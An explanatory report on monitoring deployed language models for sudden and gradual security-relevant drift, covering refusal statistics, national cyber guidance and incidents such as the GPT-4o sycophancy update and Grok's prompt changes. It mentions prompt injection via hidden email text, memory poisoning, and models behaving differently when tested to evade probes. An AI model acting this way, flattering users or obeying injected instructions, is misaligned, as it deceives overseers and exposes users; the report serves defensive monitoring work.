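# Detecting abrupt and gradual drift in the security-relevant behaviour of deployed language models

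## What drift in a deployed model is and why its speed matters

Most people and businesses that use large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, send text to a model that another company runs on its own machines and get text back. The company tests the model before release, but the service keeps changing afterwards. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, warns that a model which passed its safety tests at launch may be a different model a month later, under the same name. Behavioural drift is a change over time in the distribution of a system's outputs for comparable inputs. Some drift is harmless or even an improvement, but some makes the system easier to attack or misuse. The speed of harmful drift matters because a monitor built to detect an overnight change can miss one that develops gradually over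 half a year, and vice versa.

### What the deployed system includes

When people talk about "the model", they usually mean more than the model itself. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers, standards and regulations and found no consistent distinction between an AI model and an AI system. They propose a practical one for today's neural networks. The model is the trained parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), together with the architecture that determines how a computer uses them. The system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside and the configuration that connects the parts. The system prompt, which is the standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of every user's message, therefore belongs to the system and not the model, as does a database from which the software fetches documents for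 the model to read. To take an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

A deployed system is everything that produces what users receive: the weights, system prompt, filters, tools, retrieved data, and the serving software that runs the model. The definition is this broad because the other parts can change while the weights stay the same. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), a small proof of concept, varied the system prompt and the content filter around a frozen model. It reports that simple changes of this kind can significantly alter how vulnerable an application is to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. *Context Scaling* (2026) describes how behaviour can change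 more slowly. Systems that keep memories between sessions can store a poisoned summary and carry the error forward, and repeated updates to that stored material can shift refusals without any change to the weights.

### Behaviour as a probability

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the serving software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

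An unchanged model often gives the same output for the same prompt, but not reliably. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and when two tokens are nearly tied, those digits determine which one the model picks. The order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), written by developers of serving software, names varying batch size as the largest source of this variation, so other customers' traffic can alter an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one fixed prompt alone and then in four kinds of batch. The output diverged from the original at token 58 in a batch of eight and matched it in the other three. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that this can happen but not how often.

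There are better numbers for refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts were refused on some runs and answered in part or in full on others. At temperature zero, 5 to 12% still got different verdicts, though some of those differences came from the judge, the second model that labelled the answers. Verdicts varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. These were small models, and the large hosted ones may be steadier. Even so, tests of a system like this should measure how often it refuses a request, rather than whether it does.

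Small changes in how often a system complies with a forbidden request matter because an attacker can repeat the request. If the system complies 1% of the time, an attacker who sends the request 20 times has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. If the compliance rate rises to 5%, a change that looks negligible on a chart, the attacker's chance rises to about 64%.

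### Which behaviour counts as security-relevant

Behaviour is security-relevant if a change in it alters exposure to attack or misuse. Some cases:

- A chatbot that used to turn down requests for working malware starts to fulfil some of them.
- An email assistant reads a message containing hidden text that tells it to forward the inbox, and obeys. This is prompt injection, an instruction smuggled in with the data.
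- A support bot reveals its system prompt, or another customer's records.
- A coding assistant begins to write database queries that an outsider can hijack.
- An agent, a model with tools it can operate by itself, issues a refund that nobody authorised.

Only the first of these depends solely on what the model will write. The others depend at least as much on what the operator has connected to the model. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, therefore treats prompt injection and excessive agency as application problems, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes.

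### Behavioural drift and input drift

Behavioural drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each output Y given a request X. Input drift is a change in P(X), the mix of requests that users and attackers send. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) use the term "pure covariate drift" for cases where P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not.

A change in the system and a change in the requests it receives are easy to confuse in a log file. Suppose a system refuses 95% of blatantly harmful requests and 60% of borderline ones, and receives equal numbers of each. The logged refusal rate is 77.5%. If users start sending four borderline requests for every blatant one, the rate falls to 67%, even though the system has not changed. A real weakening can also go unnoticed if users send more blatant requests, which the system still refuses.

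The usual solution is a probe set, a fixed list of test prompts that the operator sends repeatedly. Because X stays constant, any change in the outputs comes from the model's behaviour or from noise. However, the list covers only what somebody thought of in advance. If attackers invent a new trick that works, the operator is in trouble even though P(Y | X) has not changed, so input drift also needs monitoring. Ordinary server monitoring detects neither kind of drift, since a server records a reply that leaks a password as a successful request. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts silent provider updates and shifts in user traffic in the same class of failure and observes that error-rate monitoring will not trigger an alert.

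*RADE* (2026) measures behavioural drift as the probability that two successive versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as answering or abstaining, for the same request. This helps find requests that someone should review, but it treats each version as having only one outcome per request. If a system refuses a borderline prompt nine times in ten, two independent runs of the same version will produce different outcomes 18% of the time, so a reading above zero does not by itself show that anything has changed. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent drift is noise.

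### The shapes a change can take

Most of the vocabulary for drift comes from machine learning researchers, who have studied change over time under the name concept drift since the 1980s. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, illustrate concept drift with a chemical plant. Drift is sudden, or abrupt, when engineers replace a sensor with one that has a different calibration and the readings jump. It is incremental when a sensor slowly wears out and the readings pass through many intermediate values. Drift is recurring when an old pattern comes back after a time, as it would if a provider withdrew a model update.

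*Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) points out that people use "gradual" for two different processes. One is a series of small changes, as when a sensor wears out, with each state so close to the last that the change shows only over a longer period. The other is a mixture in which an old and a new source are both active and the new one supplies a growing share of the data. Webb and colleagues define the mixture's distribution at time t as (1 − f) times the old distribution plus f times the new one, where f rises from 0 to 1.

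That formula describes a staged rollout, in which a provider sends 1% of traffic to a new version, then 10%, then all of it. Each request goes to either the old version or the new one, but the average behaviour over all requests changes gradually. A series of small updates can also look gradual. If a provider ships an update every month and each one loosens refusals a little, the behaviour changes in small jumps, but over a long period it looks like a steady slope. Some authors call this stepwise drift, and others use "stepwise" as a synonym for incremental.

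It makes sense to define abrupt and gradual change relative to the measuring schedule. A change is abrupt, or a jump, if it completes between two successive measurements. It is gradual, or a slope, if it takes many measurements and each step is small compared with the noise. A three-day rollout is a slope when measured hourly and a jump when measured weekly. Similarly, Webb and colleagues formally define drift as abrupt when it lasts no longer than a chosen maximum, and they leave the choice to the application. Speed is separate from size, so even a tiny change can be a jump.

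### Where the older literature stops fitting

Most work on concept drift studies how a trained model performs as the world changes. For example, a spam filter becomes less accurate when spammers change their wording. A hosted language model can drift even when the world stays the same, because its provider can change it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged API endpoint, the address to which customers' software sends its requests.

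This undermines some of the older drift-detection tools. Gama and colleagues note that methods for detecting a change in P(Y | X) typically rely on feedback about predictive performance. The model makes a prediction, the true answer arrives later, and a change in the error rate indicates drift. An operator gets no such feedback about an injection attack that went unnoticed. A customer who does not hold the weights also can't use the standard remedy, which is to retrain the model on fresh data. That customer can return to an earlier version if the provider still offers it, or tighten the prompt and filters around the new one.

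The operator of a language model can check for drift by resending last March's prompts today and comparing the responses. A bank has no equivalent test for changes in fraud, because it cannot put last March's fraudsters in the same situation again to see whether they would behave differently.

Much of the older theory assumes stable periods with drift in between. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) argues that when drift is continual, a detector that only signals drift is of limited use, because it should be signalling all the time. An operator facing continual drift needs to know how far behaviour has moved and in which direction.

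### Why speed matters in practice

An abrupt change can usually be dated, so the operator can check what went live that day, such as a new system prompt, a filter threshold or a provider's update. If the operator caused the change, undoing it may take minutes, provided someone kept the old version. *Context Scaling* recommends versioning memories as well as models, with a separate rollback for each. If the provider caused it, the operator may have only the date to go on. *Test Before You Deploy* stresses that a silent update can alter behaviour permanently and outside the deployer's control.

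Gradual drift has no single date of change, and week-to-week comparisons can miss it every time. Suppose a system refuses 95% of the prompts in a harmful probe set, and that rate falls by half a percentage point a week. After a year it refuses 69%. The operator sends 400 probes weekly and raises an alarm whenever the rate falls more than two standard errors below the previous week's. (The standard error is the typical size of the random variation, here about 1.5 percentage points for the difference between two weeks at the start and over 3 by the end.) If the answers are treated as independent draws, this rule raises about two alarms during the year of steady decline and about one in a year on a system that never changes, a difference too small to act on. If the operator compared each week with the first week instead, the expected drop would cross the alarm threshold after roughly two months.

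The rule's false alarm rate is how often it reports a change when there is none, here once a year on an unchanged system. Detection delay is the time or number of samples between a change and the alarm. Gama and colleagues say a detector should find drift as soon as possible while staying robust to noise, but these demands conflict. Raising the threshold in the example to three standard errors cuts false alarms to about one in 14 years. But the rule then catches a real overnight fall from 95% to 90% less than 60% of the time, compared with about 85% at the lower threshold. If a rule that compares each week only with the week before misses the fall, it cannot catch it the following week, because it then compares against the lower rate. The operator could average four weeks of results before judging, which halves the noise but gives attackers up to a month longer with the weakened system. Running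 more probes reduces both false alarms and detection delay, but it costs more money.

### How much the observer can see

The number of probes a monitor needs depends on how much of the model the observer can see. Most customers have black-box access, which shows them only the output text. Grey-box access adds the probabilities of the output tokens. Full access includes the weights and the model's internal activity, and is available to the provider and to anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public).

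If the probability that a reply opens with "Sorry" falls from 0.90 to 0.85, a grey-box observer, who has access to token probabilities, can see the change almost directly, while an observer who sees only text needs to count hundreds of replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) puts the cost of hourly checks for a year at $0.14 with token probabilities, compared with $146 and $332 for two text-based methods. The cheaper check can show that something changed, but not whether the system became less safe.

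Full access to a model can even change whether its drift looks abrupt or gradual. Kaplan trained copies of a small reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on medical advice with a rising share of subtly harmful examples. Readings of the model's internal state shifted steadily as the share rose. With up to three-quarters of the examples harmful, the answers still looked like those of a copy trained only on correct advice, and the change appeared only at 90%. When the reasoning step was switched off, the same copies' answers also shifted steadily. The experiment varied the training data of one model and did not track a deployed model over time. If the same changes had happened over months in service, an outside observer testing the default setting would have recorded a long flat line and then a jump, and would have looked for a cause in the week of the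 jump.

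## What national cyber agencies ask operators to monitor

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 16 other countries published joint guidelines asking organisations to monitor their AI systems for both sudden and gradual changes. A British code of practice and then a European standard reused the sentence containing this request, with small changes. None of the three documents covers how to detect such changes.

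### One requirement in three documents

NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* recommend that organisations measure the outputs and performance of their model and system so that they can observe "sudden and gradual changes in behaviour affecting security". Organisations should also be able to recognise intrusions, compromises and natural data drift. The guidelines are mainly for anyone who puts an AI system into service under their own name, including both the firm that made a model and a shop that builds a chatbot on it.

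Provision 12.4 of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (31 January 2025) rewords this. Organisations should monitor the performance of their models and system over time to detect "sudden or gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security". The provision no longer mentions "outputs", which makes it slightly less useful for monitoring refusals. A model's performance can improve in the ordinary sense, with faster and more accurate responses, while it complies with more harmful requests. Data drift now appears in provision 12.2, on analysing logs.

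The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then copied provision 12.4 word for word as provision 5.4.2-4 of its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted this standard, also known as EN 304 223, on 8 December, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The version from Estonia's standards body, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has been valid since 31 December, and its catalogue entry lists no linked directive or regulation. The UK government planned to align its code with the European text, according to a January 2026 report on Wired-Gov, a site that carries government news.

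### Who should act, and how firmly

Provision 12.4 applies to "System Operators", who deploy an AI model or system within their own infrastructure, and to "Developers", who create or adapt one. A company can be both, and one that writes a system prompt for a hosted model and connects the model to a customer database arguably is. The provision gives both groups the same task without dividing it between them, so each can assume the other is doing it.

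In the UK code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so even a "shall" binds only organisations that have chosen to follow it. Provision 12.4 uses "should" and names no metric, threshold or interval. An operator who looks at a dashboard once a year and one who sends 400 probes every week could both say they follow it.

Several other provisions bear on drift, and the UK and European texts match closely on all of them.

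| UK code | ETSI standard | Who | Strength | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3.1 | 5.2.1-3.1 | System Operators | should | The ability to restore a known good state |
| 7.3 | 5.2.3-3 | Both | shall | Fresh evaluations of released models they intend to use |
| 8.3 | 5.2.4-3 | Developers | should | An audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration |
| 11.2 | 5.4.1-2 | Developers | should | New security tests for a major update, as for a new version |
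| 11.3 | 5.4.1-3 | Developers | should | Help for operators in evaluating model changes, such as previews and versioned APIs |
| 12.1 | 5.4.2-1 | System Operators | shall | Logs of system and user actions |
| 12.2 | 5.4.2-2 | System Operators | should | Analysis of those logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour |
| 12.3 | 5.4.2-3 | Both | should | Monitoring of internal states where it helps against security threats |
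| 12.4 | 5.4.2-4 | Both | should | Monitoring for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour |

An operator could meet the two "shall" provisions in this table without measuring how a running system's behaviour changes. Provision 12.1 requires logs, but reading them is only recommended. Provision 7.3 requires tests of a model that the operator intends to use, which would cover a new version it adopts knowingly but not one introduced without notice.

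The recommendation on major updates has a similar gap, because neither text defines "major". If a provider loosens refusals through small monthly updates that don't count as major, none of them triggers new security tests, and after a year the system may behave quite differently from the version last tested. Only provision 12.4 would cover the accumulated change.

In the 2023 guidelines, NCSC and CISA recommend automated updates by default, but warn in the same passage that changes to data, models or prompts can change behaviour. Automated updates make sense for ordinary software, where an unpatched bug is usually the greater danger, but an update that fixes one vulnerability in a language model can also change which unrelated requests it refuses. Updating automatically without testing can therefore introduce the drift that operators are meant to detect. Versioned APIs reduce this risk by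 letting customers choose which model version they use, which gives them time to compare the old and new versions before switching.

Developers "shall" notify operators of security updates, and operators "shall" tell end-users before updating a model. For other model changes, developers only "should" notify operators under provision 11.3, so an operator may not know about a change in time to warn its users.

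The known good state can also be hard to restore. An operator can put back saved copies of its system prompt, filters and document store, but not a hosted model that the provider has withdrawn. The operator also needs a record of how the system behaved in that state to check that the restored system behaves the same way.

Two further ETSI documents may supply some of the missing detail. In January 2026, Wired-Gov described TS 104 216, a specification for assessing conformity with the European standard, as still in development. Assessors will need some rule for what counts as evidence of monitoring under 5.4.2-4. ETSI has also announced TR 104 159, a technical report that will apply the standard to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. The announced subjects are deepfakes, misinformation and disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, so the report may cover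 leaks in more detail than refusals or injected instructions.

### The implementation guide's four cases

The UK government commissioned a companion to the code from a security architect at the technology company Kainos, and officials from the NCSC and the responsible ministry reviewed each draft. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, takes four imaginary organisations through the provisions. For provision 12.4 the general advice is to use drift detection tools, and the four cases come out as follows:

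- An organisation such as a retailer, hospital or local council builds a chatbot on a language model that another firm runs. The entry reads: "No action taken, as user prompts are not used for model training."
- A software company runs a fraud detector that goes on learning from new transactions. It monitors for drift with statistical tests on the distribution of transactions, because fraudsters who hide behind VPNs and proxies make location a poorer clue.
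- A company that trains its own language model and sells access to it watches for new slang, emojis and jargon that could slip past its content filters and help people jailbreak the model.
- A small organisation that releases an open-access language model does nothing, because it does no online training (training that continues while the model is in use) and the model is new.

Provision 12.4 is about changes in behaviour, but all four answers focus on changes in data. The two organisations that do act both monitor inputs, one tracking transactions and the other users' language. Input drift is worth monitoring, but a test on the distribution of incoming requests cannot detect that a system has begun to answer the same requests differently.

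The reason given for the chatbot is sound, but it rules out only one cause of drift. If nobody trains the model on users' prompts, users cannot gradually make its behaviour worse through that training, whether by accident or on purpose. The provider can still change the model or the software around it, and the chatbot's owner can edit the system prompt or add documents. Of these changes, the owner is least likely to know about the provider's.

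The reasoning is better for the open-access model in one respect, because published weights do not change on a user's own machine. But a model does not stay new for long. One of the guide's examples of this scenario is a law firm that combines the open model with its confidential casework, which will grow every week. The contents of that casework partly determine whether the firm's assistant reveals one client's details when asked about another.

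A hospital that reads the guide's entry for its own case will find an explicit statement that it need not act. A defender of the guide could argue that its examples are not rulings, since Sotiropoulos allows other ways to meet each provision and the guide leaves the question of how to verify conformity to standards bodies. The chatbot's owner might also use a pinned version, a dated model identifier that the provider offers as a fixed snapshot. That would remove much of the risk while the provider keeps it available, but the guide's answer does not depend on the owner doing so.

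ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems*, published in May 2025, repeats "No action taken" for the chatbot and gives the same reason. The European standard, EN 304 223, refers readers to this guide for implementation examples.

### What the guide asks of the same chatbot elsewhere

Some of the chatbot owner's tasks under other provisions concern drift. When the owner switches to a new major version of the underlying model, Sotiropoulos recommends automated tests to check that the guardrails still work (provision 11.2). Staff should have a test environment for new releases (11.3). If a user reports an inappropriate answer, specialists should find out whether it stems from "model updates, adversarial inputs, or misconfigurations" (10.3). This is hard to do without measurements from before the update, because an investigator who sees only current answers cannot tell whether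 the chatbot answered differently before.

Under 12.1 the owner logs metadata such as timestamps, session identifiers and response times, and keeps it for a year. It avoids storing full prompts and responses unless they are anonymised or needed for troubleshooting. Privacy law gives good reasons for this, but metadata does not show whether the chatbot refused a request or leaked a record. Probes help because the operator writes them itself and, if they run against test data, can keep every prompt and answer for years without storing anything about a customer.

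Under 12.2, the owner sets an alert for when failed user queries exceed a threshold, which could indicate a problem with the underlying model or the prompt. The guide also recommends tracking user feedback and how often conversations need a human, because these "can reveal gradual degradation". ETSI's version puts this last recommendation under the provision on internal states (5.4.2-3), although user feedback is not really an internal state of a model. The guide therefore does cover slow decline in the chatbot, but outside the provision on gradual change.

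These measures can miss successful attacks because they count dissatisfied users, and a user who has just obtained something forbidden is not dissatisfied. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day, of which 300 end in a failed query. Twenty of the conversations are attempts to get other customers' records, and 19 of those fail. If the system weakens so that only ten fail, successful thefts rise from one a day to ten, while the number of failed queries drops from 300 to 291. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 17, so the drop would be hard to notice. An alert set for a rise in failures would not trigger, and anyone who did notice the drop might take it for an improvement.

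The chatbot again gets "no action" under Provision 12.3, but for a stronger reason. Another party operates the model, so the owner can't see inside it. In Kaplan's experiment, the internal readings shifted before the answers did, so the provider can see some kinds of drift first.

The guide doesn't set an exact monitoring interval, but it says "regularly" can mean continuously, daily or weekly for high-risk systems, and quarterly or annually for lower-risk ones. The choice affects which changes a monitor catches. In the earlier example, the refusal rate falls by half a percentage point a week, or 6.5 points between quarterly checks. The rule of two standard errors then has a roughly 90% chance of raising the alarm at the end of the first quarter. But if the rate had fallen by 6.5 points overnight, attackers could have had up to 13 weeks to exploit the weakened system before the next quarterly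 check. An operator who wants to catch both gradual and sudden falls can measure weekly and compare each reading with an old one as well as a recent one.

### Systems that learn while in use

For provision 12.4, the guide refers readers to the NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, particularly the one on continual learning. Continual learning usually means that training continues after deployment. For security purposes, however, the NCSC says the term can cover "any time that your model's behaviour is affected by data collected during operation", and it warns that this is not always obvious.

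That definition covers much more than the reason given for leaving the chatbot alone suggests. A chatbot that saves notes about customers between sessions, or retrieves passages from past support tickets, collects data during operation and behaves differently because of it. It is learning in the NCSC's sense even though nobody has trained the model on a user's prompt, and an attacker who can write a support ticket can influence what it learns. The definition does not cover changes a provider makes to the model for reasons unconnected with the operator's data.

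The NCSC sees continual learning as useful because it can correct drift and makes a model harder to attack by changing it over time. However, it also lets possibly untrusted people alter the model's behaviour, and retraining can make a model forget correct behaviour, particularly near the limits of its competence. A retrained model may give quite different results, so the agency recommends treating it as a new model and, where necessary, testing it as rigorously as the original release.

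Its practical suggestions come closer to a monitoring design than anything in the UK code. The operator tracks metrics for each update and compares them with "the original or previous update". When a metric diverges by a given amount, a person checks. The operator can run the old and new models side by side, or release the new one to a small group of users first. It should be able to roll back if it finds poisoned or mislabelled data.

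The NCSC leaves operators to choose between the "original or previous" version as the baseline, and to set the "given amount", according to their application and appetite for risk. Comparing only with the previous update can miss gradual drift, as the refusal-rate example shows. If the operator compares with the original instead, intended improvements will eventually add up to enough change to keep the alarm on permanently.

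### Joint guidance from the United States and its partners

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has led two further documents. It published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) that April with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the document is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed. Most businesses that use language models are in this position.

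The agencies ask operators to monitor inputs, outputs and the system's behaviour, and to watch for data drift and frequent or repetitive inputs, which they class as possible signs that someone has compromised the model or is making automated attempts to do so. A probe set consists of repetitive inputs, so an operator who follows this advice should mark its own probes to keep them from repeatedly triggering false alerts.

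The NSA document also recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, which is more than the UK guide recommends for its chatbot. It advises operators to monitor the model's architecture and configuration settings for unauthorised changes. This is an easy way to catch some abrupt changes, because comparing today's configuration file with yesterday's needs no statistics, but it works only for the parts that the operator can see.

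The agencies advise operators to run a full evaluation before putting a new version into service, and to confirm that accuracy, performance and security test results are within "acceptable limits". They again leave operators to set those limits. The advice suits an organisation that decides when to update, but a customer of a hosted model may be unable to test a new version before it starts answering users.

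The second document, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), followed on 22 May 2025 and concerns the data that organisations use to train and run AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) that it builds on the first. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) directs it in particular to defence suppliers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarises its three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift.

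The 2024 document treats drift as a possible symptom of an attack, while the 2025 one lists it as a risk alongside malicious modification. An operator following both has to work out whether drift comes from an attack or has a harmless cause. The speed of the drift is weak evidence, since an attacker can poison data slowly and a harmless update can change behaviour suddenly.

France's cyber agency, ANSSI, published a more general document with international partners, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), for the Paris AI summit that February. It advocates analysing the risks of each deployment and understanding the supply chain behind it, which it divides into computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. For detecting drift, the useful result of such an analysis would be a list of the outside parties who can change the system's behaviour, so that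 operators can test for those changes.

### What practitioners told NIST was missing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected evidence on how far guidance of this kind falls short. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people from companies, universities and evaluation firms. The team found the papers by starting from a handful of known ones, following their references and taking suggestions from the workshops. It then sorted the workshop comments and the papers' findings into gaps, barriers and open questions.

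The result describes what worries people who work on monitoring. Because it isn't a survey, it can't show how many operators lack a baseline or how often drift goes unnoticed. Nobody recorded the workshops, and the quotations come from notes. The literature search ended in June 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

Attendees complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". By then the UK code was several months old and ETSI had just published the first version of its specification. Some of the attendees, many of them American, may not have known of either. But neither document would have resolved their more specific complaints that organisations do not know exactly what to measure or what to do when they find an anomaly.

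One attendee asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Provision 12.4 leaves these numbers out. Setting them sensibly requires measuring how much a system's results vary when nothing has changed, and participants described the measurement of this uncertainty as underappreciated and even ignored.

Another barrier to monitoring is the shortage of reliable correct answers. Dolin and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, point out that labels for live data often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. This is a bigger problem for monitoring the accuracy of a chatbot's medical answers, which an expert has to check, than for monitoring whether it refuses requests for malware. The operator already knows that the right response to such a request is a refusal, and needs only a judge that can recognise one.

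Rao and colleagues list the detection of drift itself as a barrier. One participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift. Such a loop can hide drift. If an operator strengthens the system prompt every time the refusal rate dips, the measured rate stays flat and the operator concludes that nothing has changed, even though the underlying model is getting steadily worse at refusing and depends more and more on the prompt. An operator can expose this by also running the probes with the original prompt, which doubles the number of requests.

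Workshop participants also had no agreed answer on how often to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The question had some justification, because M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum on federal use of AI, refers to continuous monitoring. Participants also wondered whether to test on a schedule or in response to events. Testing after events saves money because the operator runs its probes only after each new prompt or announced model version. But it cannot catch an update that the operator never hears about, so any system with parts that someone else controls also needs scheduled tests.

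The workshops also left open who should do the monitoring. Providers see the model but only part of how customers use it, while customers see their own application and little of the model. One participant called this "information asymmetry in monitoring". Others said that it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and that they had no incentive to share what they find. Provision 12.4 addresses both sides but does not resolve these problems.

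Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, and this division may explain part of the neglect. They put drift, baselines and thresholds under functionality, which concerns whether a system still works as intended, and put attacks and misuse under security. A slow fall in refusals belongs to both, but a large company may well assign the two categories to different teams. The quality team would check whether answers are still helpful, the security team would look for intruders, and neither would be responsible for noticing that the system has become easier to misuse.

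Deceptive behaviour is the only barrier in their list that is specific to security. A model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it, so a drift monitor's probes could return the same reassuring results every week while the model's behaviour towards real users changes. Probes that resemble ordinary traffic reduce this risk but can't remove it.

Kemell and colleagues, also among the 87 papers, raise the possibility that useful methods already exist in research framed differently. This is clearly true of the statistical part of the problem. Manufacturers have used charts since the 1920s to separate real changes in their output from random variation, and the same arithmetic works on a weekly count of refusals.

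## Where changes come from, how fast they arrive and whether anyone is told

When refusals fall, an operator can find the cause more easily with a list of what could have changed and the pattern each change would leave over time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, name further training, compression, system prompt edits and infrastructure faults. A deployed system's behaviour can also change when its filters, its stored data or the requests it receives change.

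| Cause | What changes | Usual shape in the data |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | The model | A jump on release day |
| Edited system prompt | The standing instructions | A jump within minutes |
| Changed filter | The classifier, or the traffic it covers | A jump, often on one topic only |
| Compression | The precision of the stored weights | A jump on the day of the switch |
| Serving fault | Routing, or the code that picks tokens | A jump for some requests, whose share can grow |
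| Staged rollout | The share of traffic on the new version | A slope over hours or days, then a plateau |
| Repeated fine-tuning | The model, many times over | A staircase that resembles a slope |
| Learning from users | The model, through their feedback | A jump at the next release, or a slope if training never stops |
| Growing memory or retrieved data | The text that the model reads | A slope, at a different speed for each user |
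| Shifting inputs | The requests | A slope as usage changes, a jump when a new attack spreads |

Most of these causes produce abrupt changes, because companies ship software in separate releases. Gradual changes come from material that accumulates or from an update that reaches a growing share of traffic.

### New weights under an old name

A customer's software names a model in every request. The name can be an alias, which the provider can point to different weights at any time. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered an alias called deepseek-chat since May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) count ten documented releases behind that name in nineteen months, or about one every two months. DeepSeek published release notes that allowed customers to date each jump, but customers who didn't read them would have received no error message when the answers changed.

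*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023), the best-known early measurement of such differences, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of code answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. Many readers concluded that the model was getting worse, but some of the declines came from changes in format or habit rather than ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running as pasted even when the code was sound. They also noticed that a test of recognising prime numbers had used only primes, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "yes" to nearly always answering "no" seemed to lose an ability it may never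 have had.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents a later case in detail. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was more sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew they had a problem. They edited the system prompt that night to soften the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

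The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company released it. OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

The safety tests that could have blocked the launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. An operator who probes only with harmful requests could miss the same kind of change. OpenAI doesn't report that the update made GPT-4o comply with more of those requests, so its relevance to security is indirect. An operator who probed every Wednesday would also have missed the update, because they would have measured the old version on 23 April and the restored old version on 30 April.

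### Edited system prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a changed system prompt altered its behaviour. In February Grok briefly censored certain sources. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, and it gave the same explanation for the second incident in May, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

xAI's statement, which appears in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, dates the May change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th. Someone had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed the same day. The person responsible had got round xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about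 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code upstream of Grok and brought outdated instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's account. Staff saw bad answers the next morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours before they disabled the bot, which had by then praised Hitler in public. xAI looked for the cause by removing instructions and testing the results. It blamed three passages, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and one that instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.

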